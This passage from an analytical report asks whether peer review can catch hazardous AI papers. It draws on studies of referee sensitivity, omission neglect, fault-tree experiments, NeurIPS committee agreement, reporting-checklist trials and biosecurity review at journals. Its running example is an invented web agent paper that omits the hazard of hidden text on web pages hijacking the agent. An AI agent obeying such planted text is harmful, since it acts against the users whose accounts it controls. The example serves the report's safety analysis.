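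A conference could have novices check whether a paper has a section on hazards, but a token paragraph would pass. A registration number is harder to fake because anyone can look up the dated public record it refers to, and a "Broader impact" section has no such record. Telling a token analysis from a real one, or noticing that a careful one has missed the main hazard, is much more like checking the harms item.

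Oddly, the ordinary referees raised concerns about harms reporting in 12 of the 48 papers that reported harms adequately (25%) but only 7 of the 71 that did not (9.9%). Perhaps a passage on side effects gives referees something to comment on. If so, an AI paper that discusses its risks openly might attract more criticism than one that omits them, which would give authors a reason to leave them out. The numbers are small, though, and with nine items to compare, one odd result could be due to chance.

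### How many referees would it take?

If one panel misses most omissions, a conference could try a larger panel. The harms figures allow a rough estimate of how large. Let *p* be the chance that a single referee flags inadequate harms reporting. If referees work independently and all have the same chance, a panel of 2.5 misses the fault with probability (1 − *p*)^2.5. The observed miss rate was 90.1%, so

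(1 − *p*)^2.5 = 0.901, which gives *p* ≈ 0.041.

Each referee therefore has about a 4% chance of raising the problem. To catch it 90% of the time, a panel of *n* referees must bring the miss rate down to 10%:

*n* = ln(0.10) / ln(1 − 0.041) ≈ 55.

With the overall sensitivity of 20%, *p* comes to about 8.5% and *n* to about 26.

Both figures are probably too low, because referees for the same paper are not fully independent and some omissions are presumably much harder to spot than others. Assuming 2.5 referees for every paper, when the actual number ranged from one to eight, adds a smaller error.

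Even if a conference could find 55 referees for a paper, the false alarms would make the result worthless. Panels of 2.5 referees raised concerns about harms in 25% of the adequate papers. On the same assumptions, 55 referees would raise them in 99.8%. For the average CONSORT item, 26 referees would complain about 93% of the papers that reported it completely. Adding referees of the same kind mostly adds more uninformative comments.

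Referees in the *BMJ* trial each found about 30% of the major planted errors, several times the 8.5% per-referee rate estimated here for gaps in reporting. This difference is consistent with omissions being harder to notice, but the comparison is loose because the *BMJ* referees knew they were in a study and were reading much worse papers. The 8.5% rate could also partly reflect referees who saw gaps and did not care.

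### Why people overlook what isn't there

Experiments in psychology suggest that caring is only part of the explanation. In one standard design, an animal or a person sees two displays that differ in a single feature, such as a dot, and must learn which one brings a reward. Subjects learn quickly when the display with the dot brings the reward, but much more slowly, and sometimes not at all, when the display without the dot does, although both tasks contain the same information. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect.

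A related finding from consumer research is omission neglect, the tendency to judge from the information present without allowing for what is missing. Someone who knows only two facts about a camera should have a weaker opinion of it than someone who knows ten. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments on why people with limited information often form opinions that are more extreme and confident than they should be. As the title suggests, people give too much weight to the facts in front of them. A referee with nine pages of strong results could form a firm view of a paper in the same way.

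Noticing a gap doesn't always help. *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026) describes how consumers who notice that information is missing often fill it in with a guess, and then feel as if they know. Similarly, a referee who sees no account of safeguards in a paper from a respected laboratory might assume that the laboratory must have some.

People are also slow to suspect that information was left out on purpose. Harvard Business Review's *Missing product information doesn't bother consumers as much as it should* describes experiments in which people were too forgiving of sellers who deliberately withheld relevant information. Many buyers did not notice the omission, or did not think the seller might have something to hide unless the omission was strongly flagged. Game theory predicts instead that buyers will treat silence as bad news, since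 a seller with good news would share it.

Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation*, found that people were more sensitive to missing information about a product when they were thinking in concrete rather than abstract terms. If this carries over to refereeing, "Could a stranger use this agent to empty someone's bank account?" should work better on a review form than "Have the authors considered societal impact?"

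This evidence comes from shoppers, who have little training and little at stake. Experts reading about their own subject might do better, and an older experiment tested this with material similar to a hazard analysis.

### Deleted branches on a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment the three had published in 1978, which used a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) plus a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

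Some participants saw the full tree, and others saw it with three of its six branches deleted. The causes on the deleted branches still exist, so anyone who noticed the deletion should have moved those causes' share into "all other problems".

| Participants and deleted branches | "All other" on the full tree | "All other" on the pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition and mischief deleted | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
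| Students; battery, fuel and engine deleted | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition and mischief deleted | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The second pruned tree left out the battery, which many drivers would think of first, but students still attributed only 22.7% of failures to causes not shown. They assigned most of the missing share to the remaining branches.

Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, were almost as insensitive to the deletions as lay people, but the study's figures suggest the mechanics did somewhat better than that. On the same pruned tree, students moved about 16% of the missing share into "all other problems" and mechanics moved about 41%. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the pruned one, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study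 comparing experts with laymen, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still failed to adjust fully.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people overlook causes missing from a fault tree. People might fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure what belongs under which heading (ambiguity), or trust that whoever drew the tree would have included anything important (credibility). Availability was the main explanation. That is discouraging for peer review, because telling referees to be more sceptical could make them less trusting of the authors but wouldn't bring a particular hazard to mind.

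The participants were estimating shares and nobody told them to look for missing branches, so the experiment shows what people fail to notice unprompted. A referee reading a table of hazards is in much the same position. If the invented web agent paper left out the row about hidden text on web pages, a referee would probably treat the four remaining hazards as nearly the whole risk. In a second experiment, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a pruned tree thought the car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete hazard analysis could similarly make a system look safer than a complete one would.

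### Software inspections

Software engineers have studied a similar problem in requirements documents, which state what a program must do. If a requirement is missing, programmers may build exactly what the document describes and still produce the wrong system. Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections*, tested ways of reading such documents with 48 graduate students. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies.

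Teams of three inspected the specifications of a water-level monitor (24 pages) and a car's cruise control (31 pages). The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, none of which they had planted. They divided the faults into omissions, where the document leaves out important information, and commissions, where it contains something wrong, redundant or ambiguous. Omissions could concern what the system does, how well it performs, the environment it runs in or its connections to other systems.

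Every reader received this list of fault types, and some received nothing else. Others also had a checklist of questions like those large companies used, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" A third group worked from scenarios, in which each team member followed a set procedure for finding one class of fault and left the other classes to colleagues.

Among both students and professionals, readers with checklists did no better than readers without them. Scenarios raised the detection rate. In the student experiment, readers with a scenario found more of the faults it targeted and no fewer of the others. Team meetings made no net difference, because teams found new faults in the meeting but failed to record about as many that individuals had found beforehand.

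The checklist and COBPeer were quite different aids, which may explain why the checklist result seems to contradict the novices' success with COBPeer. COBPeer's bullet points state what the text should contain, so a reader can look for it and answer yes or no. The checklist question "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" leaves the reader to work out what the interfaces are, and an interface that the document never mentions won't be among them. The comparison group in the software experiments also had a list that named omissions as a kind of fault, which ordinary referees usually lack. To show a benefit, the checklist therefore had to help readers more than that list did.

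For hazards, a scenario might have one referee trace everything the web agent reads and ask what happens if an attacker wrote it. That would lead the referee directly to the hidden text, but it would take the referee's time and require someone who knows enough to write the procedure.

Software inspections also show why omissions are hard to count. Porter and his colleagues compiled their lists of known faults by examining the documents themselves. If omissions are harder to notice, the researchers missed some too. Readers weren't marked down for missing faults that weren't on the lists, so the measured detection rates for omissions would be too high. CONSORT partly solves this problem for medical trials by listing in advance what a report should contain, but no such list exists for the hazards of a new AI system.

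## How far do two sets of referees agree about the same paper?

Researchers can give one paper to two panels of referees and compare their reports, even when nobody knows the right answers in advance. If one panel says that a needed hazard analysis is missing and the other doesn't, either the second panel missed a real omission or the first raised a false alarm.

Disagreement between panels sets a minimum error rate. If two panels answer a yes-or-no question differently on 20% of papers, one of them is wrong about each of those papers, so their error rates must average at least 10%. The true rate could be much higher, because both panels can miss the same omission. Most studies of agreement, however, have asked whether a paper deserves publication, which is a vaguer question.

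### Referees at journals

Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17, about a sixth of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement. This may be an overestimate. Among the studies that measured agreement by correlation, those with more manuscripts reported lower agreement, probably because small studies were easier to publish when they found high agreement. Agreement was no better in the natural sciences than in the social sciences.

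Kravitz, Franks and colleagues (2010), in *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, examined 5,881 reviews of 2,264 manuscripts at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. Kappa for the choice between rejecting a paper and giving it a further chance was 0.11. Referees recommended rejection in 28% of reviews, so if they had agreed only by chance, a second referee would have wanted to reject 28% of the papers that the first one did. With a kappa of 0.11 the figure is

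0.28 + 0.11 × (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.36.

When one referee wanted to reject a paper, a second referee disagreed almost two times in three. Recommendations depended slightly more on the referee than on the manuscript. Kravitz and colleagues calculate that a journal would need 18 referees per paper for their combined recommendation to reach a reliability of 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

The editors still took these recommendations seriously. They rejected 20% of manuscripts when no referee recommended rejection, 71% when the referees were divided and 88% when all of them recommended it. An objection from a minority of referees could therefore greatly reduce a manuscript's chance of acceptance at this journal.

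Not everyone accepts that agreement is this poor. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, an analysis of the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, argues that the usual kappa statistic understates agreement and that researchers should use alternatives such as Gwet's. On an alternative measure, the journal's referees agreed substantially about acceptance, but not about rejection.

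The objection is partly right, because kappa can be low even when judges agree on nearly everything, if one answer is much more common than the other. For a safety gate, though, the alternative, Gwet's measure, can be far too high. Suppose two panels each flag 20 of 1,000 papers for missing hazard analysis, and only 3 papers are flagged by both. The panels agree on 966 papers, 963 of which neither flagged. Kappa is 0.13 and Gwet's measure is 0.96. But the conference needs to know about the 37 papers that at least one panel flagged. If all 37 are correctly flagged, each panel caught at most 54% of the omissions. If only the 3 shared flags are right, 17 of each panel's 20 flags were false alarms.

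### Two committees at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has twice tested how well two committees agree over the whole review process, from the first reviews to the decision. In 2014 its program chairs picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). The 2021 chairs ran a larger version, and this time the committees did not know that another committee was reviewing the same papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

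| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Acceptances that the other committee did not share | 49% | 51% |
| Kappa, calculated from these counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

If the conference had repeated its review with different people, they would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. Two committees accepting papers at random at the 2021 rate would have disagreed on 35% of papers, and the second would have rejected about 77% of the papers the first accepted.

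The 23% disagreement rate for 2021 depends on what counts as a disagreement. It includes, as agreements, 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and excluding these raises the rate to 26.6%. But many of the disagreements were close, and the rate falls to 16% if a rejection and a weak acceptance count as agreement whenever the area chair had marked the decision as one that could change.

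Beygelzimer and colleagues also asked area chairs and senior area chairs why the committees had differed. In about half of the responses, they said that the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had not, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. The program chairs eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. Several referees and an area chair had recommended each of those papers. Four may be an undercount, because the comparison could not reveal flaws that both committees missed.

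The committees agreed much less about which papers to highlight with a talk. One committee chose 29 and the other 25, with only 3 in common, which was 8% better than chance. A gate for severe hazards would also have to pick out a few papers from thousands. But choosing the most exciting papers is partly a matter of taste, and referees might agree more about a specific danger.

Cortes and Lawrence later examined where the 2014 disagreement came from. They treated each score as the sum of three parts: the quality that all referees saw in the paper, the referee's general leniency, and the referee's personal opinion of the paper. Once they removed leniency, about half of the remaining variation was personal opinion. When they simulated a conference with that much subjectivity and three referees per paper, each committee accepted about 63% of the papers the other accepted. For the real committees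 the figure was about half, which is within the margin of error.

They also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers (0.05), and a weak but significant one among the 680 rejected papers they could trace (0.22). They conclude that the referees were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. That may not help peer review catch hazardous papers, because a method that makes fraud easier could be excellent research and widely cited.

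### Estimates since 2021

According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), the two NeurIPS experiments are still the only direct measurements of this kind. Huang estimated the disagreement rate for another large AI conference, ICLR, by fitting a statistical model to the public scores of 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025 and simulating a second committee. The simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no clear trend. The model slightly underestimates disagreement. With four referees per paper, it predicted 21.9% for NeurIPS 2021, where the actual rate was 26.6%.

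Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found that agreement did fall in the scores referees gave before any discussion. The estimated correlation between two reviews of the same paper dropped from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, while the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. In their simulation, a repeat of the 2027 review would keep only 47% of the accepted papers, compared with 56% in 2023. Up to 2025, referees of the same paper differed about as much as before, but fewer papers stood out from the rest, so careless refereeing doesn't seem to be the main cause. Most of the decline in 2027 came from fewer reviews per paper and a rating scale with four levels instead of six.

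Referees gave the final scores Huang used after reading the authors' replies and one another's reviews. At ICLR 2025, this stage raised the correlation between two reviews of a paper from 0.15 to 0.33. At NeurIPS 2021, however, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586. Discussion can evidently increase agreement within a panel without increasing its agreement with another panel.

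### When disagreement is useful

Referees may also disagree because they make different but correct criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A second human referee made only 25.8% of the criticisms the first had made. Yet experts in the same fields judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best referee to be correct, and 79% of those from the worst. Most of the unmatched criticisms must therefore have been correct too.

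Lee, in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, argues that researchers who treat low agreement as damning overlook legitimate disagreements of this kind. Bornmann and colleagues mention the same view. An editor who picks a generalist and a specialist should expect them to agree less than two specialists would, but may get a better assessment from the pair.

Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, used a language model to extract the separate problems raised in each ICLR review. At ICLR 2027, the average review raised 7.3 problems, and three reviews of the same paper together raised 19.0 different ones, down from 19.9 a year earlier. Overlap between reviews rose from 12.0% to 21.3% over the same period. Part of that increase came from reviews that a detector flagged as written or edited by a language model.

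But if referees keep finding different faults, there must be many that none of them has found. Gusev's third review still added about 5.5 new problems to those in the other two. We can roughly estimate what a panel misses from Kim's figures, with the method ecologists use to count fish. They mark one catch and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If a second referee finds 26% of the faults the first one found, each referee presumably finds about 26% of all the faults, and three would find about 59% (1 − 0.74³). The 26% is close to the roughly 30% of planted errors that *BMJ* referees found, but it is probably too high for obscure faults, because the estimate assumes that all faults are equally easy to notice.

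Diversity helps with hazards only if someone on the panel is looking for them. Three machine learning specialists could raise 19 different problems with the experiments and none with the consequences. The area chair must also be willing to act on one referee's concern. If three referees each have an independent 30% chance of noticing an omission, two or more of them will notice it only 22% of the time. A panel that waits for a majority would therefore catch fewer omissions than a single referee would alone.

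It is hard to tell how often a lone referee's concern survives. Among ICLR papers that were not withdrawn, Arbuzov and colleagues found that about three in ten had a single score well below the others. In half of these cases, the low scorer later raised the score. Of those papers, 53% were accepted, compared with 19% of the papers whose low score stayed the same. Some authors presumably answered the objection, but some referees may just have given up. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* reports that some reviewers raised their scores merely to end the argument with the authors, while remaining silent or critical in private.

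The argument that disagreement is useful applies much more to referees within a panel than to separate panels. Two good panels might differ on almost everything else, but if assessing hazards were part of their job, both should notice when a paper has a severe hazard and doesn't analyse it.

### Agreement on merit and agreement on an omission

Suppose two committees review the invented web agent paper, and both accept it because the agent works so well. They agree completely, but neither has noticed that the hazard analysis is missing. If both did notice, one might accept the paper on the understanding that the authors will add the analysis while the other rejects it, so they would disagree about the paper despite agreeing about the omission. Agreement on hazards could therefore be much better or much worse than the kappa of 0.34 for acceptance.

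In the 2014 experiment, referees gave each paper a quality score and said whether it might have a major impact on the field. The two committees agreed less about impact than about quality, with a correlation of 0.27 for the impact answers and 0.55 for the average quality scores, even though the same referees answered both questions. Some of that gap may come from the answer format, since the quality scale had ten points and the impact question only two options. The 2021 committees agreed even less about ethics. Each flagged about 20 papers, but they had only three in common.

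Referees might agree more if they were asked about a specific concern. Kim and colleagues had two experts independently judge 908 criticisms made by humans or AI systems, and the experts agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 86% of cases. That is far above the 26% of criticisms that a second referee raised unprompted, which suggests that referees differ more in what they think to mention than in what they would say if asked. However, the experts considered most of the criticisms correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.28, so they often disagreed about which criticisms were wrong.

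## Do checklists, reminders or specialist referees catch more omissions?

Chauvin and colleagues found that novices using a structured form caught far more incomplete reporting than ordinary referees did without one. But the novices worked outside the journals' own review, and no author had to respond to them. Other researchers have tested checklists, reminders and extra referees on live submissions. In each trial, the researchers randomly selected which manuscripts got the extra help, and assessors scored the papers without being told which had received it.

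This test is harder because the assessors scored revised or published papers. An intervention could succeed only if someone noticed the omission, asked for the missing information and got it from the authors.

### Asking the authors

Many journals do no more than endorse a reporting guideline in their instructions to authors. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research* describes a systematic review of nine guidelines that reached no firm conclusion on whether endorsement makes papers more complete.

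A journal can go further and have authors fill in a checklist. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested this on 1,689 manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, using ARRIVE, the reporting guideline for animal experiments. One randomly assigned group of authors received an email saying that their paper could not proceed until they had completed the checklist and listed the page covering each item. But after a second request the journal let papers through without a checklist, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers.

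The journal accepted 340 papers from the control group and 332 from the checklist group, 301 of them with a completed checklist. No paper in either group met all 38 items. The median paper met 39.5% of the relevant items in the checklist group and 36.8% in the control group. The requests lengthened the median wait for an academic editor from 9 days to 13.

Only one item clearly improved. The share of papers that described how the animals were kept rose from 52% to 74%. This includes details like temperature, lighting and food, which any laboratory can look up and add in a sentence. The share that reported blinded assessment of the results hardly differed (18.8% without the checklist, 19.2% with it). Perhaps a checklist gets authors to write down what they already know but doesn't make them do work they have skipped. A hazard analysis is often missing because nobody did one, though unlike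 blinding, it can still be done after the experiment.

### Reminding the referees

Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, tested two interventions at once at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical weekly. About half of the manuscripts went to a statistician as well as the usual two clinical referees. Separately, the clinical referees for about half of the manuscripts received a letter that enclosed a checklist and suggested guidelines such as CONSORT. Two assessors scored 115 papers before and after review on 36 aspects of reporting, with a possible total of 36 to 180.

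The letter added 0.9 points to the improvement, which could easily be due to chance. The letter was a weak prompt because it offered referees a choice of documents and nobody asked whether they had used any.

Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, tested a more specific reminder. When a referee agreed to review a randomised trial for one of seven journals, the editorial office emailed them a list of ten important CONSORT items that authors often report badly. The email briefly explained each item and told the referee to ask the authors for anything missing. A second experiment did the same for trial protocols at *BMJ Open*, using SPIRIT, the equivalent guideline.

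Among 243 published trial reports, the reminder group adequately reported 69.3% of the ten items, compared with 66.6% in the control group. For 178 published protocols, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The upper limits of the confidence intervals were gains of 8.0 and 6.3 percentage points, which are both less than one item in ten.

Speich and colleagues also cite a 2022 trial by Jones and colleagues in which referees received each study's registered main outcome. The referees could spot a switched outcome without looking up the register, but the published papers matched the registered outcomes no better. Difficulty in noticing switched outcomes therefore can't fully explain why they get published.

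Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid referees with a high workload may not want more tasks and may know the guidelines no better than authors do. But the referees might also have asked for the missing items without getting them. Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal?*, reexamined the referees' reports from the two reminder experiments and found some support for this. Reminded referees did ask for more of the listed items, but journals rejected some of those papers and some authors ignored the requests.

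That is more encouraging than the main result for using peer review as a safety gate. A conference needs a referee to raise the problem before it can stop a paper, but it can then act without the authors' cooperation.

### Adding a specialist

In the 2007 trial, adding a statistician made a much bigger difference than the letter. Papers reviewed only by clinicians improved by 4.5 to 4.7 points, and those also reviewed by a statistician improved by 9.1 to 11.3. Cobo and colleagues put the effect at 5.5 points. This is under 4% of the scale's range, but adding a statistician roughly doubled the improvement from review. Some of the largest gains were in statistical methods, clarity and study design.

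The published 95% confidence interval for that effect, 4.3 to 6.7, looks too narrow. The spread of scores in the paper implies roughly 3.2 to 7.8, which is still clearly above zero. The same correction gives about −1.4 to 3.2 for the guideline letter, so the letter may have had a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from statistical expertise. Cobo and colleagues point out that these papers had an extra referee as well as a different kind of referee. A third clinician might have helped too, but no group received one.

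Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review on quality*, combined the two ideas at the same journal. A senior statistician compared each paper with the relevant guideline and wrote about 13 requests per paper for whatever was missing. Reading a paper took 28 minutes on average, and writing the review took another 41. The journal sent out these reviews for 51 papers, while 41 others received only the ordinary reviews.

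The extra review added 0.25 points on a five-point scale of overall quality (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54), which was not statistically significant and fell short of the 0.40 the researchers had hoped for. However, 43% of papers improved with the extra review, compared with 20% without it. Authors followed the statistician's requests less fully than those of the ordinary referees, possibly because they first saw the guideline after finishing their studies.

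The narrowest task produced the clearest gain. *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial at *BMJ Open* in which a PhD student who knew CONSORT well checked just eight core items. The student wrote exact requests, with model sentences from the guideline, and the editor sent them to the authors with the referees' reports. One request asked authors to say who was blinded, not just call the trial "double-blind".

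Twelve of the 24 papers received this check. After revision, the checked papers reported an average of 7.01 of the eight items adequately, compared with 5.68 for the others. Adjusted for starting quality, the difference was 1.43 items (0.31 to 2.58), or about 18 percentage points. Authors revised nine papers in each group. Six of the checked papers ended up complete, compared with one of the others, which had been complete from the start.

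The journal rejected the remaining six papers, so they had no final version to score. Blanco and colleagues assigned them assumed scores, giving higher scores to worse papers because they considered rejecting a badly reported trial a success. That is debatable, but the result doesn't depend on it, since the difference was 1.75 items without those six papers.

### Comparing the interventions

| Who does the extra work | What follows if an item is missing | Trial | Effect |
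|---|---|---|---|
| Author completes a checklist | Nothing, because nobody compares it with the paper | Hair and colleagues | Median share of items met: 39.5% against 36.8% |
| Ordinary referees receive suggested guidelines | Referee decides whether to use them | Cobo and colleagues, 2007 | +0.9 on a scale of 36 to 180, not significant |
| Ordinary referees receive ten items by email | Referee is supposed to ask the authors | Speich and colleagues | +2.7 and +0.5 percentage points, not significant |
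| Statistician reviews the paper | Authors receive an extra review | Cobo and colleagues, 2007 | +5.5 on a scale of 36 to 180 |
| Statistician works through a guideline | Authors receive a list of requests | Cobo and colleagues, 2011 | +0.25 on a scale of 1 to 5, not significant |
| Guideline specialist checks eight items | Editor sends exact requests with the decision | Blanco and colleagues | +1.43 items out of eight |

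The results in the table favour specialists, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence against reminders and checklists that nobody verifies. The three specialist trials in the table covered 231 papers at two journals, while the disappointing results for reminders and author checklists come from 421 and 672 published papers respectively. The statistician Erik Cobo was an author of all three specialist trials. Speich and colleagues write that expert checking showed a strong improvement in two trials, but the main result of one of them, the 2011 trial, was not significant.

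The 2016 meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, found similar results. Adding a statistician improved the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations (0.19 to 0.98), while using a checklist brought no significant improvement. Both statistician trials it pooled took place at *Medicina Clínica*. Its checklist category combines the 2007 letter, which ordinary referees could ignore, with the 2011 trial, in which a statistician did all the checking. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence about how well a checklist works when it is someone's job to use it.

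Time probably explains much of the difference between reminders and specialists. Blanco's specialist needed 87 minutes to check eight items and write up the requests, about four fifths of the time that untrained *BMJ* referees spent on a whole paper. A referee who checked the items in a ten-item reminder as carefully would spend almost twice as long on the review, without pay. Most referees who receive such an email will presumably skim the list and focus on the parts of the paper that interest them.

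A specialist with one task can focus on it and gets better at it with repetition. Responsibility is also clearer, because when three referees and an editor could all ask about a missing item, each can assume that someone else will. Blanco and colleagues also cite a survey in which some editors feared that ordinary referees would say less about a paper's importance and novelty if they had to check guidelines.

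The effect of enforcement is harder to judge, because none of these trials held papers back until they were complete. In Blanco's trial, three of the nine checked and revised papers still had gaps. Hair and colleagues contrast their result with reports that papers in *Nature* journals improved after those journals introduced a mandatory checklist with substantial involvement from editors. Those studies compared papers from before and after the change, so something else may have caused part of the improvement. Still, authors plausibly take a checklist more seriously when they expect an editor to read it.

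### Ticking the box

Blanco and colleagues included only papers whose authors had submitted a completed CONSORT checklist. Even so, before review, those papers adequately reported an average of about 4.6 of the eight core items.

The same pattern is stronger in the animal studies. One item on the ARRIVE checklist requires an explanation of how the researchers decided on the number of animals. Of the 301 accepted papers with a completed checklist, 23 met this requirement. Some authors may have honestly marked the item as not applicable, but nobody at the journal checked.

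This doesn't require dishonesty, since an author who has written "double-blind" may sincerely believe that the paper covers blinding. A page number on a checklist shows that the author thinks a passage answers the question, but someone has to read the page to tell whether it does. A completed form could even make an omission harder to catch if referees take it as proof, although these trials did not test that.

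A completed checklist is more useful to someone who intends to verify its answers. Blanco's specialist used the authors' checklists to find the relevant passages in their papers. AI conferences also ask authors to complete a checklist, and its answers could be used the same way if someone were assigned to check them.

### From reporting items to hazards

Suppose the invented web agent paper's checklist is marked "yes" for societal impact and refers to Section 6, which has two sentences about responsible use. A specialist referee could ask for a list of what the agent can do while logged in to a user's accounts, and for how often hidden text on a web page hijacked it. This is much like asking who exactly was blinded in a "double-blind" trial. Blanco's result is therefore encouraging for papers with no hazard analysis or only a token one.

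The evidence is less encouraging for a careful analysis that misses the main hazard. CONSORT items are largely the same from one trial to the next, so one PhD student could check papers from many medical specialties. Someone checking for hazards has to know what the particular system could do. *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles* points out that even medical guidelines leave it unclear what a complete report would contain for items such as the background and rationale.

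Trained assessors can still disagree about whether a paper reports something. Hair and colleagues required their assessors to pass a test on practice manuscripts before scoring real ones. Agreement between assessors (kappa) was 0.90 on whether the title named the species, but −0.03, no better than chance, on whether the paper explicitly stated the unit of analysis for at least one statistical test. Whether a paper has analysed its most serious hazard is a much vaguer question than either of these.

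A list of hazards would also need regular revision. According to the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the guideline first appeared in 1996 and its developers updated it in 2001 and 2010. For the 2025 version, they reviewed the literature and built a database of evidence. Randomised trials change slowly enough for updates that far apart, but a hazard list for web agents could be out of date within a year.

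Blanco and colleagues argue that a completeness check should generally aim to improve a paper, not decide whether it is accepted, because authors can often fix reporting problems. Authors can also add a missing hazard analysis, but testing the mitigations may take weeks, and an honest analysis might conclude that they should not release the model at all. A specialist who can only request changes cannot make authors comply, so someone at the conference would need the power to hold the paper back.

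These trials also did not measure how many requests were unnecessary. That matters more for hazards, which many AI papers do not need to analyse, than for CONSORT, whose core items apply to nearly every randomised trial. At 87 minutes per paper, checking 10,000 submissions would take 14,500 hours, so a conference would have to choose which papers to send to its specialists. Any hazardous paper it left out would not get the check.

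## What have biology, chemistry and computer security gained from reviewing papers for hazards?

Some journals and conferences outside AI already select hazardous papers for extra review. Life-science journals began doing this in 2003, and the leading computer security conferences followed more recently. Both fields have some evidence of what this review catches, but neither has measured how much it misses.

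### Biosecurity review at journals

Biologists call research "dual-use" if people could use its results for harm as well as good. That describes most of biology, so in 2007 a US government advisory board proposed a narrower category, dual-use research of concern, for work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals or the environment.

A 2001 paper on mousepox was an early cause of worry. Australian scientists trying to make a contraceptive for rodents had added a gene to the virus, and the altered virus killed even immunised mice. Other scientists feared that the same technique could make smallpox deadlier. In 2003, 32 journal editors, most of them based in the US, agreed voluntary guidelines for reviewing such papers, according to Rappert's *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (2014). They would modify a paper, or if necessary reject it,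 where "the potential harm of publication outweighs the potential societal benefits".

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has an unusually thorough screening procedure. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) reports that software searches each manuscript sent to ASM's 16 journals for worrying keywords, including the names of germs and toxins on a government list. Staff also go through a set of questions about the manuscript's dual-use potential. Flagged papers go to the editor-in-chief and sometimes to a committee that includes current and former government biosecurity advisers. Referees can also alert the editor by ticking a box, according to *Science Editor*, a magazine for journal editors. *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* instead ask authors to flag their own work if it may be dual-use.

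These procedures flag very few papers. Rappert reports that ASM journals received 16,000 manuscripts after adopting the 2003 guidelines and sent 3 of them for extra biosecurity review. Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of its 74,000 biology submissions from 2005 to 2008 as potentially dual-use and rejected none of them for that reason. As of 2023, ASM had never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns.

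These counts could mean that hazardous papers are very rare or that reviewers miss most of them. If the three ASM manuscripts were the only hazardous ones, reviewers caught them all, but if there were 30, they caught only 10%. Rereading a random sample of the unflagged manuscripts could show which is true. If reviewers had missed 27 among nearly 16,000, though, the sample would need about 1,700 manuscripts to have a 95% chance of including even one. Rappert found no systematic data even on what journals had flagged and decided, which would be much easier to collect.

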